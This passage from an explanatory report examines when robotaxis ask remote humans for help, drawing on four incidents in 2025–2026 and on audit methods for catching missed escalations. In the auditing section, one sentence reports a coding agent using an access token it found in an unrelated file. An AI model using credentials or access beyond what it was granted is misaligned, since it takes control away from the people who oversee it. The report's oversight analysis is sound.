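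CPUC (2024) promised that data from the new reports would "inform public understanding". So far the public has seen little of Waymo's data. The company claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports and released the power-cut figure as a voluntary exception. When Waymo and an industry association warned in 2024 that people might misinterpret the data, the commission called the concern premature because it had not yet decided what to publish.

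### Seven companies, no request rate

Neither agency asks companies how often remote sessions take place, for example per mile or per trip. Senator Markey asked seven companies for this figure in February 2026, along with the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. None of them gave him a rate.

Interiano wrote that the frequency "varies" but that Aurora was confident in its procedures. Tesla's letter skipped the question and said at the end that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Nuro warned that details about its technology and operations could create security vulnerabilities. Zoox explained when its cars ask for help but not how often, and Motional gave only the share of its requests that involved static obstacles.

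Waymo argued that the raw number of requests for help is not material, mainly because its cars resolve the vast majority before a person answers. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 requests in 100,000 miles. The cars resolve 900 of them on their own, and 20 of the 100 that people answer change what the car does. The fleet asks for help once every 100 miles, but a human changes its plan only once every 5,000 miles, so using the request rate to measure dependence on humans would overstate it by a factor of fifty.

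But this is an argument for publishing the second figure as well, which Markey had asked for in the same question. Waymo's position is also hard to reconcile with its statement in the same letter that improvements to its system have "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile. If the rate reveals nothing important about how well the system performs, a fall in it is not evidence of improvement.

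May Mobility argued that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead, and that its own rate changes quickly as its technology develops. The first point is correct. Suppose a second fleet asks for help only when it is stuck. It makes 200 requests in 100,000 miles, and 150 of them change the car's plan. It asks a fifth as often as the first fleet but depends on people more than seven times as much. Given the experience with miles per disengagement, May Mobility has good reason to expect people to rank the companies anyway.

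Still, a regulator can deal with this by defining what counts as a request, as the CPUC did for stoppages. Even without a common definition, readers could compare each company's figures with its earlier ones if the company announced any change in how it counted. A rate that changes quickly can still be published, but it needs frequent updates.

The concerns about competition and security have some merit. A rival that knew Waymo's request rate could estimate how much human labour each mile requires and how fast that amount is falling. An attacker might learn from a detailed log which places or situations cause problems for the cars. A yearly average for the whole fleet would reveal much less. A company could also give the details to a regulator in confidence. Waymo complained that Markey's request offered no legal assurance of confidentiality, but that objection would not apply to a regulator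 that could provide it.

By contrast, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that lawmakers and the public need the rate to understand how autonomous the cars really are and what risks they pose. It is especially concerned about Tesla, whose operators may drive a car remotely.

The rate at which people change a car's plan would help show how autonomous the cars are. A company's claims of autonomy would look much weaker if people changed the plan on every second trip than if they did so once in a thousand trips. But a low rate can also mean that the cars fail to detect their mistakes, because a car that drives into wet concrete without requesting help lowers the rate.

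Crash records are more direct evidence of safety in normal conditions, since they show how the car and its remote helpers perform together. The request rate is more useful for judging what would happen without the helpers. Two fleets with equally few crashes on ordinary days could differ greatly in how many cars would get stuck if a control centre lost its connection.

### How publishing a count could change behaviour

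A company whose reputation depends on a number has a reason to improve that number whether or not its cars improve. The quickest way to lower a request rate is to lower the escalation threshold.

In the earlier example, an error costs 200, a question costs 10 and the human is right 97 per cent of the time, so by the threshold formula a car should ask when it is less than 92 per cent sure. If publication adds 10 in bad publicity to the company's cost for each request, the company's best threshold falls to 87 per cent. A car that is 89 per cent sure will then act, at an average cost of 22, even though asking would cost only 16 excluding the publicity. The company avoids some embarrassment, but passengers and other road users bear much of the harm from the extra mistakes.

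As with a long queue, the threshold would hardly change in cases where a mistake could injure someone, provided the company weighs such mistakes properly. The greater risk is that managers set a target such as "20 per cent fewer requests" and engineers meet it by lowering a single threshold that applies to every kind of case.

Disengagement reports similarly tempted companies to tell test drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. It is hard to know whether any company did so, because a missed takeover would appear in the records only if it led to a crash.

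This risk is a good reason not to publish the number of requests alone, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing. If companies also had to report how often their cars went wrong without asking, lowering the threshold would improve one figure and worsen the other. The immobilization count may already offset the request count a little, because a car that asks early and gets a good answer is less likely to need someone to move it.

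## Case reports: four ways escalation has gone wrong

Four episodes between December 2025 and November 2026 show more clearly than regulators' counts how an agent's choice to act, ask or stop goes wrong. In San Francisco, cars sent more requests than people could answer promptly. In Austin, an operator gave a wrong answer. On freeways in Arizona and California, cars drove into closed lanes. In Wuhan, at least 100 cars halted on the same day.

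### San Francisco: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo gave the CPUC this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights are out, but the cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
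| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park its cars or call them back |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Answers usually come promptly, but that evening they were often slow, and some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion.

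Waymo doesn't explain why the trouble started five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set a few minutes before 5 pm, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge, but this is a guess.

In over 96 per cent of the fleet's 1,593 stoppage events, the car resumed driving autonomously. People retrieved the remaining cars, some of which had parked out of the way. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move.

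At the two-minute minimum, the 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours, and the true total must be higher. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, but Waymo gave no durations. A car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes and then drove on would count among the 96 per cent. The commission also asked whether the stopped cars had passengers. Waymo answered with its general advice to riders, which is to stay seated with the seatbelt on, though they may leave if they choose.

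The count may also overstate the problem. Waymo points out that some cars were held up by heavy traffic, other people's erratic driving or a stationary vehicle in front, rather than by dark signals. It gives no figure for an ordinary Saturday, so outsiders can't work out how many stops the power cut caused.

The weak point was the fallback, because a car that got no answer kept waiting where it did harm. Driving on without an answer would not clearly have been better. A mistake at a dark junction can injure someone, and queueing theory gives little reason to lower the threshold for driving on when the risk is that serious. But a car could ask as it approaches the junction and, if no answer comes in time, pull in at the kerb or take a side street.

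Waymo has since made two changes. One is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can react sooner. If requests exceeded what the team could answer by five a minute, 275 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension of rides. If staff took cars off the road after ten minutes, the queue would stop at 50.

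Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions they send. The added context can justify greater confidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that one signal in 1,000 is out on an ordinary day. A car classifies 99 per cent of the signals that are out as dark, but because of glare or a lorry in the way, it also classifies one working signal in 2,000 as dark. Over a million signals, it will be right about 990 dark signals and wrong about roughly 500. A signal it classifies as dark is therefore really out only 66 per cent of the time, so the car has good reason to ask. In a marked region where 80 per cent of signals are out, the same classification would be correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

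In this example, the car asks less often because it has more information, while its threshold for asking stays the same. This is much safer than raising the threshold when operators are busy. But the mark only helps the car decide whether the signal is out. The car must still judge whether other drivers will let it cross. If staff leave the mark in place after the power returns, cars will be too quick to conclude that a signal they can't see properly is dark.

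Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its new rules to address. That seems too confident, because both changes deal with power cuts and the alert responds to requests about traffic signals. After an earthquake, cars might instead send requests about rubble, broken water mains and people in the road, and the queue could grow just as fast without setting off the alert.

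### Austin: a wrong answer

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next.

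An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

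The car had escalated well. It had already stopped, it had no passenger to delay, and its question was about the fact that mattered. The human answered wrongly, and the car acted on that answer.

All seven companies that answered Senator Markey had given assurances that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but the assurances differ in strength. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey quotes Zoox as writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo as writing only that its system "can also reject" suggestions. The Austin case shows that a car able to reject advice may still accept bad advice, which is consistent with Waymo's statement. The case doesn't show how a Zoox vehicle would behave, but Zoox's promise would be hard for any company to keep when the car has asked about something it can't settle itself.

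However, a car doesn't have to trust the answer completely. Suppose operators answer 1,000 such questions, the signals are active in 600 of the cases, and the operators are right 97 per cent of the time. They will say "No" 406 times, and 18 of those answers will be wrong. So even with good operators, about 4.4 per cent of the "No" answers would send a car past a bus that is loading children. If a wrong pass is 500 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should go only when the chance of error is below 0.2 per cent, so a single "No" is far from enough.

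Sending those 406 cases to a second operator would leave about half a wrong pass on average, or 0.14 per cent of the cases in which both operators say "No". At a cost of 10 per question, the extra check costs 4,060 and prevents more than 17 wrong passes, so it is worthwhile if a wrong pass costs more than about 23 times as much as a question. As with a majority vote, this assumes that the operators' mistakes are independent. The car could also keep watching until the bus folds in its arms or drives away. A "Yes" doesn't need a second opinion, because a mistake then causes only a short delay.

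The NTSB doesn't explain why the assistant said "No". Markey's office asks about two possible causes, the lack of a US driving licence and an outdated picture from a slow connection, but both look unlikely. Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this assistant was in Michigan. The bus had its arms out both when the car stopped and when it set off again, so a picture a second or two old should still have shown them. The wording of the question may have contributed, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The flashing lights may also have looked dark in a poor video feed, though the arms should still have been visible. Settling this would require the recording the assistant saw and an interview with the assistant.

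A month before the Austin incident, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles because of how they behaved around school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, said that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus would drive on while its signals were still on. The remedy was new software, which can correct the car's own decisions but not an operator's wrong answer. If the update makes cars refer more school bus decisions to operators, the operators' accuracy will matter even more.

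Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). To judge the remedy, investigators will need to separate the cars that set off on their own from those that someone told to go. The NTSB's account of the Austin case, released on 3 March 2026, gives no probable cause, and the agency intends to issue safety recommendations.

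Even a correct instruction can become dangerous when circumstances change. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily blocked its view of them. The officer was at the scene, but a remote operator's permission has the same weakness. A car should stop treating "go" as permission when it can no longer confirm the conditions that justified it.

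### Freeways: driving into closed lanes

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, and its cars were soon driving into roadworks. The table combines the spring events from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, with the autumn events from a later recall, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

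| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One event in Phoenix, in which a closure sign on a ramp did not stop entry to planned roadworks |
| 19 April | Five more events of the same kind in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |

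*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who said that during a drive in May the car went through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police, and that they "felt utterly helpless". Waymo took its cars off the freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. Freeway driving resumed in some places on 25 June, and in the Bay Area around the end of July.

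The autumn incidents came after that update. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three days later three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The California DMV dates a three-car entry on Route 101 to 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These may be separate events. If they are the same one, the date matters, because an entry on 5 November would not be evidence about an update made the next day. Waymo's date of 9 November is less flattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

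Another Waymo car came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280, where police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or an accident ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because they had kept entering work zones after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways. The company reports no collisions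 or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

Waymo doesn't say in its report on the spring recall whether any of these cars asked for help, and the DMV didn't mention remote assistance in its reasons for the ban. Waymo does promise in the report "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that have entered a work zone. This could mean that earlier cars asked and got too little help, that they never asked, or that staff had no good way to step in, so the incidents shouldn't be treated as proven failures to ask.

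Each possibility has its own remedy. Waymo attributes the May entries to two faults, which may have occurred together. In some cases the car may have failed to recognise the work zone, so it had no reason to request help, whatever its threshold. In others it put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. A car with that fault might detect a line of cones and cross it anyway to keep clear of a truck. Better confidence estimates wouldn't help, because the fault is in the penalties the software assigns to its options. If cars did request help and operators answered wrongly or late, the company would also need to look at its staff and screens.

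A car at freeway speed has little time for any of this. At 65 mph it covers 290 metres in ten seconds, and over a kilometre in the 40 seconds or more that people needed to handle a request in the workstation experiment. A car that first notices the cones when it reaches them can't wait for advice at that speed, and stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous too.

One part of the spring remedy deals with this sensibly by making the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. Slowing down does little harm, so it requires much less certainty than leaving the road. If slowing down does 5 units of harm and driving through a work zone at full speed does 1,000 on average, the car should slow whenever the chance of a work zone is above 0.5 per cent. At 30 mph, the car travels only 134 metres in ten seconds, which leaves more room for an operator to help.

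Waymo also made operational changes to identify planned roadworks in advance. The Phoenix closures were scheduled, so this should work better for them than asking an operator on the spot. It can't help with traffic breaks, which police start as needed. An operator who saw patrol cars weaving across the road would probably understand at once that nobody should overtake, but only if the car flagged the scene as unclear and sent it to them.

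The ban is a crude escalation threshold. It removes a whole class of cases from the cars because nobody can yet show that they recognise the dangerous ones. Passengers lose time on slower roads, but the protection doesn't depend on a car detecting its own mistake. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no date for lifting the ban, and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That proof should include what the cars do when they are unsure and how long they take to get an answer.

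### Wuhan: a failure shared by the fleet

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted in Wuhan. China later paused new permits.

So many halts on one day almost certainly had a common cause. If each of 1,000 cars had a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, independently of the others, the fleet would average one breakdown a day and would practically never have 100. The common cause is not known. The cars might have lost a network connection or a central server, or received a faulty map or software update, any of which would fit the number that stopped.

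The cause determines whether remote help could have made a difference. If the cars lost their connection, each may have carried out its safe fallback as designed, and the harm came from 100 cars doing so at once. Extra operators could not have helped, because no request would have reached them. If the connection worked and the driving software failed, operators might have been able to move the cars, but they would have faced a sudden queue of requests like the one in San Francisco. To determine which happened, investigators would need to know whether the cars sent requests and whether anyone received them.

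Some precautions would help in either case. Cars that can reach the kerb without a connection block fewer streets when they stop. A company can also send each software update to a small part of the fleet first, so that a faulty update sent to 5 per cent of 1,000 cars stops at most 50. A pause on new permits limits how many more cars could be caught in the next failure, but the cars already on the road would depend just as much on a shared system.

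### What the cases leave out

None of these cases gives a failure rate. Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. That is about one incident per 360 closures if its cars met 100 closures a day, or one per 18,000 if they met 5,000 a day. The recall would list the same incidents at either rate, but a car with the lower rate might be better than many human drivers.

The wrong answer in Austin is equally hard to judge. We would expect one wrong answer in about 33 questions if operators are right 97 per cent of the time, and one in 1,000 if they are right 99.9 per cent of the time. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo might not compare badly with ordinary drivers.

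Some mistakes are also much easier to find than others. The bus in Austin had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and another driver filmed the car at the traffic break. A wrong answer about which of two lanes is open would probably leave no such evidence if nothing hit the car. School buses may appear often in the records partly because they carry cameras.

These case reports include none of the requests that went well. Nobody opens an investigation when an operator correctly answers a car's question about a school bus and the car waits for the children to board. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars crossed many dark junctions without trouble, and operators presumably answered many questions in time, but the company published neither number. A useful record would give the number of questions of each kind, the share that operators answered correctly and the time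 they took, along with a sample of the occasions when the car didn't ask.

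## Auditing: how to check a threshold in use

An audit that starts from an agent's requests for help can find needless questions and wrong answers, but not the questions the agent failed to ask. When a robotaxi asks a remote human whether a lane is open, its company gets a record of the question, the answer and what the car did next. If the car drives on when it should have asked, there is no such record, and unless it hits something or somebody films it, the company will learn of the mistake only by searching through decisions that looked ordinary at the time.

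### Selective labels

This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome needed to judge it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail: if a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have come back. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that had repayment data only for loans its officers had approved. He could check the software when it would have refused a loan the officers approved, but not when it would have approved a loan they refused.

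Records of remote assistance don't show what a human would have advised when the agent acted without asking, or what would have happened if the agent had carried out a plan the operator rejected. Suppose a company wants to know whether its cars could stop asking about some kind of obstacle. In 1,000 requests, the cars proposed to go ahead every time. Operators agreed 940 times, and 5 of those cases went badly. Without asking, the cars would have had an error rate of 0.5 per cent if all 60 rejected plans were sound, and 6.5 per cent if all 60 were bad.

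To narrow that range, the company can have other people review the 60 recordings, but it can't let cars ignore a random share of the rejections. It could also run a randomised trial to find out whether operators who see the car's proposed answer make more mistakes than those who don't. A method by Ben-Michael and others, which D'Amour explains, allows such a trial to measure the difference between two groups of human decision-makers without anyone guessing the missing outcomes.

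The decisions that the agent made alone are easier to audit. If people review a random sample of them, the share of mistakes in the sample is a fair estimate of the share overall. The developer can also log the inputs that the agent uses to decide whether to ask. By contrast, a judge may act on something that nobody wrote down, and in that case *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for how well an algorithm would do.

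### Reviewing what the agent did alone

A review of this kind has four steps:

1. Draw decisions at random from those the agent made without asking.
2. Reconstruct what the agent knew at that moment, and stop the recording there.
3. Ask a reviewer what the agent should have done, without revealing what it did or what happened next.
4. Compare the reviewer's answer with the agent's action.

Hiding the outcome matters because most bad decisions end harmlessly. A reviewer who knows that the car got through the junction will tend to approve of how it did so. The reviewer also needs to see more than the finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. Tidy code, for example, wouldn't show that the agent had used an access token it found in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did.

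Reviewers checking a simple random sample would spend nearly all their time on routine decisions, such as those made on empty roads. Suppose a fleet makes a million unassisted decisions in a month, of which 10,000 are high-stakes, such as those near school buses or roadworks. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 high-stakes decisions. The company could instead review 1,500 high-stakes decisions and 1,500 routine ones. If 2 per cent of the high-stakes decisions and 0.1 per cent of the routine ones were mistakes, reviewers would find, on average, about 30 high-stakes mistakes and 1.5 routine ones.

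The company must then correct for having oversampled high-stakes decisions. The raw share of mistakes in this sample is about 1 per cent, nearly nine times the true rate of 0.12 per cent. To correct it, the company weights each reviewed decision by the number of decisions it represents, which is 6.7 for a high-stakes decision and 660 for a routine one. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives a similar example, in which selective auditing makes an average of 0.5 look like almost 0.75. The paper's correction requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection.

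That requirement rules out auditing only the cases the agent found difficult. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with labels that AI assigns to research records, criticises the common practice of checking only the records the AI flagged, because the important errors may be among the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sampling unflagged ones to estimate misses. A car that drives into wet concrete has probably classified the scene as routine. The company should therefore use outside information, such as published road closures, to identify high-stakes decisions, and keep sampling the routine ones.

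### Five measures

The failure of disengagement counts suggests that no single number can show whether a threshold is right. These five numbers cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measure | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on acted cases | Overconfidence about particular kinds of case | Kinds with too few reviews |
| Missed escalations | Mistakes the agent made without asking | Mistakes that reviewers make too |
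| Share of requests whose answer changed the plan | Needless questions | Operators who approve without looking |
| Operator accuracy on planted cases | Wrong or careless answers | Scenes nobody thought to plant |
| Slowest response times under load | Too few operators | Quick but wrong answers |

Calibration is most informative close to the threshold. Suppose an agent should ask a human whenever its confidence is below 95 per cent. When it acts with a stated confidence of 95 to 96 per cent, it should be wrong 4 to 5 per cent of the time. If reviewers find that 12 per cent of these actions are wrong, the agent is acting on cases it should hand over. The plans it proposed at 94 to 95 per cent should be wrong 5 to 6 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are wrong, it is asking too often. Reviewers should check each kind of case separately, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a model whose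 overconfidence on some tasks and underconfidence on others almost cancelled out.

The audit counts an escalation as missed when the agent acted alone and got it wrong, but a reviewer with the same information got it right. Even a well-chosen threshold allows some missed escalations, since an agent that is 96 per cent sure will be wrong one time in 25. The company therefore needs a separate limit for each level of harm, perhaps 1 in 100 for needless detours and 1 in 10,000 for entering a closed lane.

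The threshold sets a minimum for the share of requests in which operators should change the plan. If an agent asks only when it is less than 92 per cent sure of its plan, the plan should be wrong in more than 8 per cent of requests. If operators change only 2 per cent of plans, either the agent underestimates its accuracy or the operators are approving bad plans. The minimum doesn't apply to cars that also send questions when they are confident, as Waymo's do, unless the company counts those questions separately.

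Planted cases can distinguish needless questions from careless approvals. The company puts a recorded request with a known answer into the operator's queue, where it looks like any other, and makes sure the reply cannot reach a real car. In the earlier example of 70 operators and 100 requests a minute, one planted case per hundred requests would give 60 an hour. At that rate, the company could estimate the whole team's accuracy to within 2 percentage points in about five hours. One operator would see about seven planted cases in an eight-hour shift, so an equally precise estimate for that person would take about two months.

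The planted cases should continue through busy periods and the last hours of a shift, because accuracy measured only when reviewers are fresh and have little to do would be too high. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as an agent asks them more questions, and finds that safety is greatest when the agent escalates only some of its cases. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it fits Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

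Average response times hide the waits that do the most harm. If 990 requests take five seconds and ten take ten minutes, the average is 11 seconds, which a company could fairly describe as "a matter of seconds". The company should report response times for the slowest 1 per cent of requests at each level of load. It should also include requests that nobody answered, because omitting them would make the worst periods look better than they were.

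### How many decisions to review

The formula for a threshold with a statistical guarantee also gives the number of decisions to audit. If reviewers check about 30,000 decisions and find no missed escalations, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of missed escalations is below 1 in 10,000 decisions. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the rate they want to rule out. The table also gives the number needed if the audit allows one or two misses.

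| Rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Allowing no misses makes the audit as small as possible, but it fails many good agents. An agent that misses 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, has a 37 per cent chance of passing an audit of 30,000 reviews with no misses. Its chance rises to 53 per cent in the larger audit that allows one miss, and to 65 per cent in the one that allows two. The company must choose how many misses to allow before the audit starts. If it keeps adding reviews until the result looks good, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

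Some methods let auditors look at the results as they go. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that stay valid whenever the auditor stops, and directs experts to the labels that most affect the final result. In the paper's experiments, this approach typically reached the desired precision with fewer reviews than competing methods. One use is auditing wildlife sightings that determine biodiversity payments, and an agent's decisions could be audited in much the same way.

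At one minute each, 30,000 reviews take 500 hours. That is about 4 per cent of the hours that Waymo's 70 people on duty work in a week, but it would occupy one employee of a small company for three months. If reviewers notice only 80 per cent of missed escalations, the audit needs 37,500 decisions. If they also wrongly object to one sound decision in 1,000, they will raise about 38 false alarms, and someone will have to recheck each one.

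The 30,000 decisions must also be independent. An auditor learns much less from a hundred cars crossing the same dark junction than from a hundred cars at different junctions. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether a company may deploy an agent. The method groups cases from the same patient, customer or site in its calculation, and it doesn't count repeated runs of one task as new cases.

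### Replay and simulation

Saved cases can greatly reduce the number of agent runs an audit needs. In the setting that Chatrath and colleagues study most closely, the agent finishes its work and then either submits it or sends it to a person. The threshold doesn't affect the work itself, so a developer can run the agent once, save the results and try hundreds of thresholds on them. The developer then picks the best threshold and tests it, unchanged, on cases kept aside. The threshold passes only if the lower end of the statistical range for its reliability meets the target. If it fails, the developer may not adjust it and retest it on the same cases.

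They tried this on 16 agents that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 per cent. To reach 76 per cent with human help, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of its cases for review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better identified its mistakes. A test of accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

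The method also gives the lowest human accuracy at which the combined system still meets its target. In the earlier example, an agent decides 80 per cent of cases itself and gets 0.5 per cent of those wrong. If the target is 99 per cent correct overall, people must get at least (0.99 − 0.80 × 0.995) / 0.20 = 97 per cent of their cases right, before any allowance for sampling error. Planted cases can then be used to test whether people reach that accuracy.

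Replay works less well when asking a remote human changes what happens next. A recording can show that new software would have stopped at a junction to ask, but not how the cyclist behind would have reacted to the stopped car. The developer needs a simulation for that, which can also produce thousands of rare scenes, such as school buses in fog. Simulated scenes are good for finding missed escalations, but they can't show how often those happen on the road because they aren't a random sample of real traffic.

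### What companies say they check

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how they review remote assistance. Tesla's letter describes weekly audits of selected sessions and random audits of help requests, in which senior staff judge whether the operator acted correctly. An operator with a knowledge gap stops work for coaching. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the assistance software, and Interiano says the company reviews sessions to improve its product and policies. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into training simulations.

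Waymo measures its operators' correctness and handling time, and team leads discuss sampled cases with them each month. An operator who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. This protects the next car the operator would have helped, but it may discourage operators from reporting unnoticed mistakes. For every software release, Waymo validates that the system works as designed, including that it rejects unsafe path suggestions. This tests how the car handles advice, so a car could pass and still request help too rarely.

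All these reviews begin with a request for help. None of the letters describes a random review of decisions that a vehicle made without asking for help. Markey's questions were about remote assistance, so some companies may do such reviews but not have mentioned them.

Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, reviewed its training and working practices for remote assistance, spent several days at a site, and found that these practices followed the industry's best practice. This is useful evidence that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. Waymo's account gives no accuracy figure for operators and no rate of missed escalations, so it doesn't show whether the cars request help at the right times.

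An outsider could do some of this checking without the company's help. Cameras on school buses record the cars that pass them, and road agencies publish many planned closures. A regulator could use these records to find out which fleet cars were present, then require the company to report whether each car had asked a remote human for help. In Austin, this would have revealed that a remote human gave a wrong answer. For the closed freeway lanes, it would show whether any of the cars had sent a question, which is not clear from Waymo's recall report.

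### After an update

A software update or a new model behind a coding agent can unintentionally shift the threshold. Chatrath and colleagues require new test cases whenever a developer changes the policy after seeing the test results. A new screen for operators should also prompt a new test, because it may change how often they are right.

For each release, the company can replay the old decisions with the new software and review only those where the agent now behaves differently. If 2 per cent have changed, that means 600 reviews instead of 30,000. The company should still add new cases each time, because developers will gradually fit the software to any set they use repeatedly.

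A company may decide that small updates need only the replay. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a similar rule, which releases a change without a live experiment if its test scores are good enough. Relying on the rule alone wouldn't show when it was wrong, so the paper proposes running the experiment anyway on a random share of the changes that pass. The company could likewise give the full audit to one in ten small updates, chosen at random.

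When an audit finds a problem, one response is to raise the threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also suggests recalibrating, adding a fixed check, or narrowing the range of work the agent may do.

### Surge drills

A drill would show how well an incident team copes with a power cut, which ordinary weeks can't. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo described a team of incident managers available at all hours, with over 100 specialists to support them.

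To test how operators handle a surge, the company sends several hundred recorded requests at once to operators who are not handling live traffic. It mixes in planted cases and measures accuracy as well as speed. In the earlier example, 70 operators cleared a queue of 480 in 12 minutes, taking 30 seconds per request. If pressure and unfamiliar scenes slowed them to 42 seconds, the queue would never shrink. A staffing plan based on ordinary handling times would not account for this slowdown.

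The drill should continue until managers have decided to suspend service and the simulated cars have reached a safe place. Some drills should simulate a surge in a kind of request that the company's alerts weren't built for, to test whether anyone notices. The company should also cut the connection to some cars on a closed track and see where they stop.

### The safety case

California now requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The January 2026 text of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires the description of remote assistance to cover what triggers it, the response times, what the remote assistant can see, how the company tested operations with the expected delays, and how it rehearses its incident plans, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises.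 A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows who may suspend the service, but it can't measure how fast operators answer.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies only to describe how their evidence supports the argument, because the full evidence may be too technical and bulky to submit. The agency may consult outside experts. A company must update the description when it applies to change its approved operating conditions, so an ordinary software update might alter the escalation threshold without prompting a new review.

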